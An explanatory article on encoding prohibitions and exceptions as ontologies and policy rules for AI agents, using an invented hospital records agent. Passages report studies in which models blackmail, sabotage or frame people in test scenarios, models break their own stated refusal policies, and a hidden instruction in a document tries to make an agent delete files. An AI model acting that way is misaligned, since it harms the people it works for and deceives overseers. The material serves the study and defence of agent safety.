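# Ontologies for Encoding Prohibitions, Exceptions and Constraints in AI Systems

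## What a normative ontology contains

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit, machine-readable definition of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A normative ontology also defines what is forbidden, permitted or required, for whom and when. Hospitals, banks and government offices already have such rules in prose. Writing them as an ontology means defining both the terms and the rules precisely enough for a program to work out whether an action falls under a prohibition. An AI system then does not have to guess from examples or loosely worded instructions.

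Take an invented case. A hospital runs a records agent, a language model that can search patient files and send documents through the hospital's software. Four rules govern what it may send:

1. The agent must not disclose health information outside the hospital.
2. It may do so with the patient's written consent.
3. It may do so to an emergency clinician who is treating the patient.
4. The emergency exception in rule 3 does not cover psychotherapy notes.

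A human clerk could follow these four sentences on the first day, because the clerk already knows that a psychotherapy note is a kind of health information, that a canteen menu is not, and that the clinic across town counts as outside. The sentences don't include this knowledge, so the hospital records it in the ontology.

The rules are close to US law but simpler. The US health department, HHS, explains that the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the federal regulation on health records, generally treats all protected health information alike. The exception is psychotherapy notes, which a provider usually cannot disclose without the patient's authorization, even to another provider for treatment.

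### Classes, relations and a first inference

A class is a kind of thing, such as HealthInformation. A subclass is a narrower class whose members all belong to the wider one, such as PsychotherapyNote within HealthInformation. An instance is a particular thing, such as note 417 in the hospital's files or Vera Holm, the patient it concerns. A relation links two things, as *treats* links Dr Pinto to Vera Holm. An axiom is a statement asserted as true in the ontology. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju, 2023) defines an ontology as a set of axioms.

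Some axioms concern classes (every psychotherapy note is health information), some concern instances (note 417 is a psychotherapy note), and others concern relations. For example, declaring *treats* irreflexive means that nobody treats themselves, which would stop a clinician from using the emergency exception to obtain her own file.

The subclass axiom has an exact meaning. Each class name stands for a set of things, and PsychotherapyNote ⊑ HealthInformation holds when the first set lies wholly inside the second. That is enough for a reasoner, a program that derives what follows from the axioms, to apply rule 1 to a document that rule 1 never names. Suppose an insurer asks the agent for note 417:

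1. Note 417 is a psychotherapy note.
2. Every psychotherapy note is health information.
3. Therefore note 417 is health information.
4. The insurer is outside the hospital.
5. Rule 1 forbids disclosing health information outside the hospital, so it forbids sending note 417 to the insurer, unless an exception applies.

In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) built a working system around this step. They wrote a single ban on reading protected health information and attached it to the top class. Their reasoner computes all subclass memberships when it loads the ontology, so the ban covers treatment plans and genetic test results, and will cover any record type later declared a subclass.

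Permissions travel down the hierarchy in the same way, which is less comfortable. If Dr Pinto is treating Holm in an emergency and asks for note 417, the reasoning that put the note under the ban also puts it under the emergency exception. Hence rule 4. A hospital that adds a new and sensitive subclass gets the ban for free, and it also gets the emergency release, whether or not anybody thought about it. (Rule 4 leaves consent alone: with Holm's written agreement the note may still go out.)

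The reasoner also does not check the first step, in which a person or another program decides that the document is a psychotherapy note. That decision can require fine distinctions. According to HHS, the term covers a mental health professional's notes on a counseling conversation that are kept separate from the rest of the record, but excludes session times, test results and summaries of the diagnosis.

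*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presents a method that applies to all 84 HIPAA clauses on transmitting information. In its formalization of those clauses, 578 of the 881 basic conditions are subjective, so enforcement cannot be fully automated. The method is meant to reduce the work of human auditors.

### What makes an ontology normative

A normative ontology needs both definitions and regulative norms, which use the defined terms to make conduct obligatory, prohibited or permitted under stated conditions. *Legal Requirements Analysis* (Abualhaija, Ceci and Briand, 2023) follows legal theory in calling a definition such as "Every psychotherapy note is health information" a constitutive norm. A hospital ontology containing only definitions could classify every document correctly, but it would not prohibit sending them all to the insurer.

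A prohibition also differs from an ordinary axiom in that it still stands after someone has broken it. A reasoner treats an axiom as a truth about the world. Suppose the hospital had written rule 1 as the axiom "health information goes only to hospital staff", and the agent then sent note 417 to the insurer. From the axiom and the transfer, a standard reasoner would derive that the insurer is hospital staff. It would report an inconsistency only if another axiom ruled that out.

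Robert Kowalski, a logician at Imperial College London, described the same problem in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, after a group there had turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a computer program. One provision bars the Secretary of State from depriving a person of citizenship unless satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for that person to remain a citizen. If a program stores this as an ordinary implication, it infers from any deprivation that the minister was suitably satisfied, so the provision constrains nobody. Kowalski instead proposed treating it as an integrity constraint, a condition that the facts must not violate, so that a deprivation without the required judgment shows up as a violation. Other systems mark the difference with explicit operators for what is forbidden, permitted and obligatory.

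### Flat lists, prompts and classifiers

Engineers often write access rules as a flat list that allows or denies each document type for each recipient. Joshi and colleagues say that Rego and Cedar, two policy languages used in industry, work this way. They object that whoever writes the rules must list every concrete record type and update the list as the files change, and that a missing type stays unprotected until a human notices.

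That is a fair complaint about a list of bans that sits beside a broad permission, such as "may send documents to partner clinics". It is weaker under default-deny, where the engine refuses any action that no rule permits, a guarantee that Joshi and colleagues concede Rego and Cedar also offer. The engine then refuses a request to send a forgotten record type. In both cases, the flat list doesn't connect psychotherapy notes to health information, so a later reader cannot tell whether a missing entry was a decision or an oversight.

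The hospital could instead paste the four rules into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each task. A capable model will almost certainly classify a psychotherapy note as health information. But the model then has to connect the note to the ban anew on each request, and the hospital has no written definition to inspect when the answer is odd. A2AS, an industry security framework for agents, relies mainly on policies in the model's context. According to Joshi and colleagues, its designers acknowledge a weakness they call "security reasoning drift", in which variation in the model's reasoning can lead to misreading or partial compliance. One advantage of the prompt is that the model can handle words nobody has defined, which a reasoner cannot do.

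A trained classifier is tied even less directly to the written rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy and training fits the classifier to whatever separates the two groups. The policy text is never an input. If the hospital changed rule 4, it would need new labels and another round of training, and it would have no formal definition to check the learned boundary against.

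OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its own model that reads a policy directly. The advantage of the ontology is that a privacy officer can find the line that produced a refusal and change it. An ontology and a classifier also work well enough together, since the classifier could identify which documents are psychotherapy notes, which the reasoner cannot do.

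### Missing facts: open and closed worlds

Vera Holm's file does not record whether she consented or refused, and the insurer now asks for her discharge letter. Whether the consent exception in rule 2 applies depends on how the program treats the missing entry.

Under the closed-world assumption, anything not stated is false. There is no consent entry, so there is no consent, rule 2 does not apply, and rule 1 forbids the disclosure. Under the open-world assumption, anything not stated is unknown. Holm may have signed a form that nobody has scanned. The program can derive neither that she consented nor that she did not, so it cannot settle whether the exception applies, and the hospital needs a further instruction for that outcome. Default-deny is the usual one. (It is easy to confuse with the closed-world assumption, but default-deny deals with a missing permission, and the closed-world assumption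 with a missing fact.)

The agent withholds the letter either way, but the closed-world version also derives that Holm did not consent, and that conclusion may be used in a report or a later decision. In the open-world version, whether Holm consented remains unknown, which is a reason to send someone to look for the form.

The closed-world assumption is not always the cautious one either. Suppose Dr Pinto, still treating Holm in an emergency, requests document 88, which the files list only as health information. Nothing states that it is a psychotherapy note, so a closed-world program concludes that it is not one. Rule 4 then has no effect, and the program releases the document under the emergency exception. If document 88 is a psychotherapy note, the same assumption that protected Holm from the insurer has led the program to disclose it.

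In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) encountered a case like this in a real statute. Their program used negation as failure, a closed-world method in which "not Q" holds when every attempt to show Q fails. This worked for most exceptions, because it is natural to proceed as if a person does not fall under an exception when nobody can show that they do.

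Negation as failure gives the wrong result for abandoned babies. The act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent, meaning a British citizen or someone settled in the country, unless the contrary is shown. When nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot show that either of them qualifies, so it treats both as not qualifying. This counts as showing the contrary, and the baby loses the citizenship that the act was meant to confer. Sergot and colleagues avoided the problem by making the program prompt its user for the negative facts about the parents only after the user had identified both of them.

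Kowalski later suggested a more general remedy: apply negation as failure only to terms whose definitions have been explicitly declared complete. The hospital could do much the same with its data. If every signed form reaches the consent register, the hospital can declare the register complete and treat a missing entry as a lack of consent, while leaving document types open. This seems better than using one assumption for everything, though it depends on the declaration being correct.

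A system that uses a language model as the judge still has to choose between an open and a closed world. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) uses a model to decide how HIPAA applies to a disclosure. When a case has no recorded consent, the prompt gives the consent field as "none stated" and instructs the model not to assume unstated facts. This instruction is consistent with an open world, but the model must return exactly one of three labels, "permit", "prohibit" or "not applicable", and none of them is for a case that the stated facts leave undecided.

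### Origins

In *Deontic Logic* (1956, reprinted from a 1951 article), Georg Henrik von Wright left permission undefined and used it to define the other terms in the logic of norms. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if not doing it is forbidden. He applied these terms to kinds of act, such as theft, rather than to individual thefts, much as rule 1 applies to a whole class of disclosures.

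The nationality program tested whether a real statute could be expressed in logic. A student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. By December, about 150 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete act would take about 500. They left vague terms as conditions in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

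Singh and colleagues write that ontologies spread into healthcare, commerce and other fields in the early 2000s, as interest grew in the Semantic Web, an effort to make web data readable by machines. The World Wide Web Consortium's two main standards for ontologies are RDF, which records facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, and OWL, which adds richer class axioms. OWL uses the open-world assumption, whereas Prolog, the language of the nationality program, uses the closed-world assumption.

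OWL has no built-in notion of a prohibition, so policy languages supply one. The W3C's Open Digital Rights Language defines duties in RDF. Joshi and colleagues use Rei, which expresses permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations (releases from an obligation) in OWL. Their prototype uses Rei rules to check each action an agent proposes. The check runs outside the language model and takes under ten milliseconds.

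## Choosing which boundaries to write as rules

Rules 1 to 4 suit a program because they all concern one act, sending a document, and depend on facts that the hospital's systems hold or could hold. The hospital also wants its records agent to be tactful with a frightened relative, notice when a request looks wrong, and cope with situations that nobody foresaw. For these, the hospital may have to rely on a learned boundary, a limit that a model acquires from training or infers from its instructions. Somebody therefore has to decide which requirements go into the ontology.

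### Predictability against coverage

A formal rule always returns the same verdict on the same facts. A privacy officer can read it before the agent is deployed, and an auditor can rerun last month's disclosures against it. The rule can also be guaranteed to hold if a policy engine (a program outside the model that applies the rules to each proposed action) must approve every transfer. Suppose the insurer writes that Vera Holm's claim lapses at noon, that her signed consent is in the post, and that she will lose thousands if the agent delays. A model might attempt the transfer in response, but the engine checks the consent register, finds no entry, and blocks it.

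Now suppose Holm did sign a form that lets the hospital write to her sister. Two days later, while asking the agent about parking, she mentions that she and her sister no longer speak. The register still shows her consent, so rule 2 still permits the letter. A human clerk would stop and ask her, and a good language model probably would too. The hospital could add a rule about withdrawn consent, but somebody would have to think of it first, and a program would still need help to recognize a withdrawal in a passing remark.

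Rules and learned boundaries also fail differently. A mistaken rule is wrong in every case it matches, which can do a lot of harm quickly but makes the mistake fairly easy to find. A learned boundary tends to fail in scattered cases, such as an odd phrasing or an unusually persuasive caller, so passing a hundred tests doesn't guarantee that it will handle the next case correctly.

### How much of a policy a program can enforce

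How much of a real policy could be written as rules is partly an empirical question. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) began by reviewing 80 benchmarks that measure whether tool-using agents are safe. They found that 49 gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without explaining the word. Together, these two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only seven stated requirements that someone could verify from a record of the agent's actions, and five were too unclear to classify.

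Hong and colleagues tried to recover the missing rules from the test cases and largely gave up. In one benchmark for agents that handle customer records, a task expects the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to judge whether a sales lead is qualified. Another task expects it to answer almost the same question. No single rule fits both labels. This is a reason to write rules even where a model will enforce them, since an author who had to state the privacy rule would have noticed the contradiction that whoever labeled the examples apparently missed.

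Five of the seven benchmarks had general rules rather than rules for a single task, and all five concerned agents with a narrow job. This makes sense because an agent that can only look up, change and cancel flights can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and an author can list many of them in advance. Much the same is true of the records agent, but not of an agent with a browser and a command line.

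For the second part of the study, the team took the policies of two of these benchmarks, τ²-Bench (an airline's customer service agent) and CAR-bench (a voice assistant in a car). They added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records. It had no policy, so they had language models write one. They then asked of each requirement whether any of six ordinary programming techniques could enforce it:

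- comparing the details of a proposed action with stored data, for example checking that the person canceling a ticket owns it;
- rejecting output that does not have the required format;
- fixing the order of actions, such as no other tool before the identity check succeeds;
- tracking where information may flow;
- asking the user for confirmation through a fixed dialogue that the model does not control;
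- replacing the model's wording with a template.

At least one technique worked for 42 of 51 requirements in the airline policy, 17 of 18 in the car policy and 34 of 57 in the medical policy, or 74% overall. Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 (95%) needed only simple checks, mostly comparisons with stored data. The other five, all medical, needed control over the order of actions or the flow of information.

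The requirements that no technique could enforce were of four kinds:

- **Persona and style.** A medical assistant should remain neutral and avoid offering medical judgment.
- **Unsupported statements.** The airline agent should give no information that neither the user nor its tools supplied.
- **Conversational procedure.** The agent should ask for the traveler's details first and the trip details afterwards. These steps take place in conversation, where there is often no tool call to hold back.
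- **Common sense.** The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

A rule writer can make some unenforceable requirements enforceable by changing them. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can check that perfectly, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". They also suggest splitting the booking conversation between agents that work in sequence, which would enforce the order of questions but require rebuilding the system.

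The team calls its 74% a conservative lower bound, because a better engineer might find checks that they missed. That seems right for these three policies, but 74% could easily be too high a forecast for a hospital's own handbook. The team chose two of the policies because they stated verifiable rules, and began the third by asking GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules. The medical policy, which is the closest to the records agent's work, also had the lowest share (60%). Even an enforceable requirement may need expert knowledge to check. The team wrote no checks for ten of the 34 medical requirements because they lacked the expertise, such as knowing which dosage units suit which drug. An ontology is a natural place to put such knowledge, but a pharmacist still has to supply it.

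### What the checks did to the agents

In the third part, Hong and colleagues ran agents on the same benchmarks with and without the checks. The agents had the full policy in their system prompt both times, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a program that enforces the rules.

| Test | Model | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Task success, no checks | Task success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
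| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile user | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

The highest rate, 78%, came from a version of the hostile medical test in which the agent built its own web requests instead of choosing among eight specific tools. With the checks in place, the rate was zero in every test because the program rejected every call that broke an enforceable requirement. The rate covers only those requirements, so an agent could score zero and still invent a diagnosis or insult a patient.

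Even for the enforceable requirements, the guarantee depends on the program's inputs. The team added a customer identity field to the cancellation tool to check that the customer owns the ticket, but the agent fills in that field. An agent that has accepted a false identity could presumably enter the ticket owner's ID and pass the check. The hospital would therefore want the login system, not the agent, to supply the identity.

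The improvement in task success is surprising because people usually expect restrictions to get in the way. After reading the logs, the team attributed it to the message a blocked call returns, which names the broken requirement and leads the agent to try something permitted instead of finishing with the wrong result. The gain was statistically clear for the car assistant and for the medical agent with the same eight tools, but not for either airline model, so it is safer to conclude only that the checks did not hurt task success.

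Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the airline violations from 52% to 20%. Both models are old by now, and a current one would probably do better still. Hong and colleagues reply that a company at risk of leaking a patient database needs to rule the leak out, which a lower average violation rate does not do. This argument is persuasive for irreversible actions, and disclosure is about as irreversible as an agent's actions get. It is less persuasive for actions that are easily undone, such as turning on a fog light.

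### The case for learned judgment

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has moved away from lists of rules. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announces a document that the company uses in training in place of an earlier list of standalone principles. The stated reason is that models need to understand why their developer wants certain behavior to apply broad principles in new situations, instead of following specific rules mechanically. The constitution keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes matters. But because it works through training, even a firm rule becomes a learned boundary, which the hospital could not rely on as it relies on a blocked call.

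Some experimental evidence supports teaching reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional test scenarios in which a model acting as an agent has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant declined the opportunity reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice reduced the rate to about 3%.

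Their most efficient training data contained no such scenarios, only conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. A dataset of these conversations about a tenth the size of the first one brought the rate down to roughly 1%. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it while consulting the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from the constitution's text. Training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also cut the blackmail rate, in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

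Blackmail is a fairly good example of why rules are not enough. An engineer writing rules for an office email agent would specify recipients, attachments and perhaps the hours of sending. A threat sent to a colleague would satisfy all of these rules, because the tool, recipient and file are permitted and only the meaning of the message is wrong. The rules could explicitly forbid threats, but a program would need a model to recognize one.

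In the same experiments, training on scenarios close to the test reduced the measured misbehavior without improving results on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it can hide a problem without fixing it. The hospital could make this mistake if it fine-tuned its agent on examples of rule 4 and tested it on more of the same. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Only some training data transfers to distant situations, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their better methods work. A hospital that buys a finished model is in an even weaker position because it usually cannot see what the training contained.

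Examples alone may also fail to determine what a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of their behavior before giving them the usual examples. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if their documents had discussed different specifications. So an organization that prefers learned judgment still has reason to write its boundaries down carefully, although training only makes a model tend to respect them, while a rule in a policy engine blocks violations.

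### Asking a model for its own policy

The hospital might be able to inspect a learned boundary by asking the model to describe it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether such descriptions match behavior. For each of 45 categories of harm, four models answered questions about when they refuse, when they comply, and whether a fictional or professional setting changes that decision. A judge model sorted each stated policy into one of four types: absolute (always refuse), conditional (refuse unless a named condition holds), adaptive (the framing of the request matters too), or too vague to test. Mittal then sent the models harmful requests in fresh conversations and calculated how often their behavior matched their stated policies.

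Averaged over the categories, o4-mini followed its stated rules 80% of the time, GPT-4.1 55%, DeepSeek-V3.1 29% and Llama-3.3-70B 25%. The score for o4-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, excludes the 13 categories for which it gave no testable policy. In by far the most common failure, a model complied with a request after claiming to refuse such requests without exception. All four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories.

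These scores may be too harsh. The first stage of grading searched for 48 refusal phrases and counted any substantial answer without one as compliance, so a politely worded refusal could be misclassified. DeepSeek-V3.1 was both the judge and one of the four models tested, and all four are well behind the present generation. But the gap is large, and rewording the requests had a large effect. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful requests and 23% of the reworded ones. If the records agent tells the privacy officer that it would never release a psychotherapy note, that is weak evidence of what it will do when the request comes in an unfamiliar form.

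### Written policies in a predictive guardrail

A written policy can also help when a model does the judging. A predictive guardrail uses a model to forecast the consequences of a proposed action and flag likely violations. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested each of seven such models with the full rules for the task and with constraints extracted from a set of training cases. On a benchmark of household tasks, they also tested the models with only generic safety advice.

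With the full rules, the forecasters could catch more of the real risks and more often name the rule at stake. With extracted or generic policies, many had high overall accuracy but were poor at detecting risky actions, especially in the household tasks. Most actions are harmless, so a forecaster can score well overall by nearly always predicting safety. The full rules did not always give the highest overall accuracy, and forecasts generally got worse further ahead, whatever the policy.

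When Zhao and colleagues let the forecasts block actions in office-style digital tasks, safety scores rose for all four agents they tested, but three of the four completed less of their work, and the average task used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Results in household tasks were mixed. In another experiment, they reversed the forecasts, so that the guardrail treated safe actions as risky and risky ones as safe. One agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1 out of 100, while its task completion score fell to 13.7. Presumably the guardrail blocked so much harmless work that the agent had few chances to break a rule. Someone who compares boundaries by safety score alone could therefore choose the reversed one.

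### A judge model that applies written rules

Some designs mix the two approaches. Google's semantic governance policies, in Preview in November 2026, keep the written rules but have a language model apply them. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, this judge evaluates each rule in its original plain English, without translating it into a policy language. A gateway intercepts every tool call the agent's model proposes and sends it to the judge with the user's request, the conversation so far and the rules. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user wanted and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the call does not run, and the agent receives a reason it can relay to the user.

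*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent with one rule, that before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. In another case, the agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts. No rule mentions deletion, but the judge denies the call because the user never asked for it. An ordinary permission check would struggle here because the agent is allowed to delete drafts.

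A judge like this might well catch Vera Holm's remark about her sister, because it reads the conversation. It would be less reliable on the consent register. The judge bases its decision on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, whom Pogorelec quotes, advises customers to put any fact that a policy depends on, such as the earnings date, into the agent's instructions. Adding one date is easy, but adding thousands of consent forms is impractical, so the agent would have to look each form up during the conversation.

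Sehrawat also warns that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends a trial period in which the judge records its verdicts without enforcing them. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google guidance that judge models can favor longer answers, change their scores when the order of the options changes, and miss unsafe outputs. The guidance concerns judges that grade AI answers, so it is unclear how much of it applies to judges that block actions, though missing something unsafe would matter at least as much there.

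Some of Google's sample rules hardly need a judge. One accepts refund requests only for $80 or less. The amount is a field in the tool call, so a single line of code could check it without error. Google Cloud also advises stating exact limits, such as "$1000", and avoiding weak phrasing like "try to avoid". This is good advice, but the more exact a rule is, the more likely it is that ordinary code could enforce it. Judges are more useful for rules that are hard to state exactly, and for comparing an action with what the user meant.

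### Rules learned from data and then inspected

World2Rules, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, works from the other direction. It learns rules from examples, as a classifier does, but the result is a short list of logical statements that a person can read. Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, applied it to runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. It works in four steps:

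1. A language model reads incident reports and extracts facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as which aircraft was landing and on which runway. A vision-language model does the same for images of routine airport traffic.
2. A logic program pairs each incident with a routine scene and searches for rules that cover the incident and exclude the scene. If it finds none, the system discards the pair, on the assumption that the extraction went wrong.
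3. The system merges the surviving pairs one at a time. After each addition the program learns the rules again from scratch, and the system keeps the new data only if some set of rules still fits everything it has accepted. If none does, it drops examples from the new pair until one does, or rejects the pair.
4. It deletes rules that explain few incidents compared with the best-supported rule.

The system produced 15 rules from 300 incident reports. One rule predicts a collision risk when an aircraft is crossing a runway on which another is landing. An air traffic controller could read all 15 in a few minutes and object to any of them, but nobody can review a neural network's weights this way.

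The rules had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 94.0% on a test of 44 incursions and 44 safe situations. Rules that GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%, and a single run of the logic program without the repeated consistency checks scored 50.8%. With ten reports, the system's rules found 36% of the incursions. With 300, they found 89%, missing about five of the 44. There were almost no false alarms, regardless of the number of reports.

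The experts did more of the work than the phrase "learned from data" suggests. They supplied the vocabulary of 13 terms, and the system cannot learn a rule about anything outside it. Wang and colleagues also wrote a set of rules by hand in the same vocabulary, to check that it could describe every test case, and these rules scored perfectly. They did not intend these rules to compete with the learned ones, and rules written for such a check should score well. Still, in a field with a small vocabulary and available experts, learning rules may not be quicker than writing them by hand.

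A hospital could try the same method on its privacy incidents and routine disclosures, once a committee had agreed on the terms. The main difficulty would be interpreting the examples. Everybody agrees that the events in aviation incident reports should not have happened, but a hospital's routine disclosures include habits that nobody has examined. If staff had been faxing full records to a friendly clinic for years, the system would treat those faxes as permitted. The privacy officer would therefore have to treat the learned rules as proposals about what the hospital should forbid, and reject some that fit the data perfectly.

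### Sorting the hospital's requirements

These results suggest an order in which the hospital could work through its requirements. For each one, the drafting team would:

1. Set it aside if the agent's behavior cannot satisfy it. A requirement to encrypt stored files belongs to the people who run the storage.
2. Name the action that it governs. If there isn't one, as with tone, leave the requirement to the model's training and instructions and check samples of its work.
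3. List the facts that decide it, and find where a program would get each fact at the moment of the action. If the agent's own word is the only source, look for another source before promising anyone a guarantee.
4. If a word still needs interpretation, draft a narrower version that a program can check, and ask the staff which cases it would get wrong.
5. Consider the worst single failure. If it is serious and irreversible, use the strict version and accept some unnecessary refusals, or send the case to a person if no strict version exists. If it is minor, a judge model or the agent itself can decide.

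Here is how six invented requirements might come out.

| Requirement | What decides it | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Send patient documents only to addresses in the hospital's directory | The address and the directory | Rule |
| Complete the identity check before opening a caller's file | Whether the check succeeded in this session | Rule about the order of actions |
| Send no more of a record than the recipient needs | The purpose, the document type and a judgment of need | Rule for document types, judge model for the rest |
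| Tell callers nothing about a patient that the file does not support | What the agent's sentences mean | Agent, with a judge model, and templates for dates and doses |
| Speak gently to relatives | Tone | Agent |
| Do not release a file to a patient who seems to be under someone else's pressure | Hints in the conversation | Judge model raises an alert, a member of staff decides |

The directory rule will sometimes block legitimate messages. If a specialist moved to a new practice last week and her new address is not in the directory yet, the agent will refuse to write to her, however urgent the case. The hospital can accept this if someone answers the phone and can add an address in a few minutes.

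The requirement about pressure is the hardest. Suppose a request arrives from Holm's own account, with her password and a valid consent form, but the messages read as if her husband were typing them. Every fact in the database supports release. No rule written in advance would separate this from an ordinary request, and blocking every patient who writes in an unusual style would be absurd. But a wrong release could endanger Holm, so the hospital should not leave the decision to a model's impression either. A judge model can hold the request and alert a nurse, who phones Holm. This works only if alerts are rare enough that staff take them seriously. The hospital can check this by running the judge for a few weeks without enforcement.

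Only part of the requirement to send no more than the recipient needs can be written as a rule. The hospital can write a rule that an insurer checking a claim may receive the discharge letter and the bill but never the nursing notes, and a program can enforce it on every request. The judge model still has to assess whether page three of a particular discharge letter is more than the insurer needs. "Needs" is an open-textured term, with clear central cases and unsettled borderline ones, and the billing office and the psychiatric ward may not mean the same thing by it. They will have to agree on the central cases before anyone can write the rule.

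## Agreeing on concepts and defining their limits

The billing office might say that an insurer needs everything that supports a claim, while the psychiatric ward might say that the insurer needs only a diagnosis code. People can also disagree about terms that look safer. All four rules depend on "health information", which clearly covers a blood test but not the canteen menu. It is harder to say whether the term covers a patient's order for a diabetic lunch or a permit for a disabled parking bay. If the hospital never discusses such cases, the programmer who sets up the classes decides them alone, and the staff find out when the agent blocks a lunch order.

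### From a word to a written definition

The hospital first decides who has the final say on each term, because the same person will rarely have it for all of them. Federal regulation already defines a psychotherapy note, so the hospital can copy that definition but cannot change it. The medical director can decide whether a clinician is "treating" a patient, because that is a medical question. Whether the contract laboratory across the road counts as "outside the hospital" depends on the contract, so the privacy officer and a lawyer should decide. Billing and psychiatry both have a fair claim to define "need", so someone must have the power to settle disagreements between them. It is much easier to name that person before a disagreement arises.

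The drafters then list competency questions, which are questions in ordinary language that the finished ontology must answer. *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Rintamäki and Pandit, 2024) lists eight for the rights assessments that the EU's AI Act requires from organizations deploying AI systems. They cover matters such as when the organization carried out the assessment, which fundamental rights the system affects, and which authorities the organization notified. The paper also records the ontology's purpose, its intended users and its scope, which is limited to one article of the act.

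The records agent could start with five questions:

1. Is this document health information?
2. Does it contain a psychotherapy note?
3. Is this recipient outside the hospital?
4. Has this patient consented in writing to this recipient getting this document?
5. Is this clinician treating this patient in an emergency now?

To answer question 4, the ontology has to connect a patient, a document and a recipient, so a box marked "consent: yes" in Vera Holm's file is not enough. The list of questions also helps the drafters decide what to leave out. None of the questions involves wards or staff grades, so the ontology doesn't need classes for them.

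Next, the drafters collect cases and sort them into clear inclusions, clear exclusions and disputed cases. For health information, an X-ray is a clear inclusion and visiting hours are a clear exclusion. The disputed cases include a lunch order, a parking permit, a reminder that names the oncology clinic, and a table of infections on a small ward. Exclusions close to the boundary are more useful than distant ones such as a canteen menu, which nobody would mistake for health information. A language model could suggest further cases, but old emails from the front desk are probably a better source. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, points out that a model may not cover the full range of a word's possible meanings if it tends to produce examples near the most common one.

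Only then do the drafters write the definition, with a scope note that settles particular cases and a source for each part. An invented entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for HealthInformation |
|---|---|
| Definition | A document, or part of one, that concerns an identifiable patient and reveals something about that patient's health or care |
| Scope note | Includes reminders that name a clinic and meal orders that reveal a diagnosis. Excludes ward statistics in which every count is ten or more |
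| Source | The federal privacy regulation for the general idea, the privacy committee's decision of 3 March for meal orders |
| Last word | The privacy officer |
| Dissent | The catering manager would exclude all meal orders, because an outside firm cooks the meals |

The catering manager has a point, because if a diabetic lunch order is health information, rule 1 forbids the agent from ordering the lunch. It is better to leave the definition alone and write a separate permission for the caterer, because what a document reveals and who may receive it are different questions. If the hospital instead declared that meal orders are not health information, rule 1 would no longer stop the agent from sending them to an insurer. Recording the objection and its reason helps whoever revises the definition later, and helps the hospital predict where complaints will come from.

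### Modeling choices

The logical form of a definition determines what a reasoner can do with it. The axiom PsychotherapyNote ⊑ HealthInformation gives a necessary condition: anything that is a psychotherapy note must also be health information. It does not let the reasoner recognize one. For that, the drafters need conditions that are jointly sufficient as well, which they write with ≡ instead of ⊑:

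PsychotherapyNote ≡ Note ⊓ ∃writtenBy.MentalHealthProfessional ⊓ ∃records.CounselingConversation ⊓ ∃keptIn.SeparateFile

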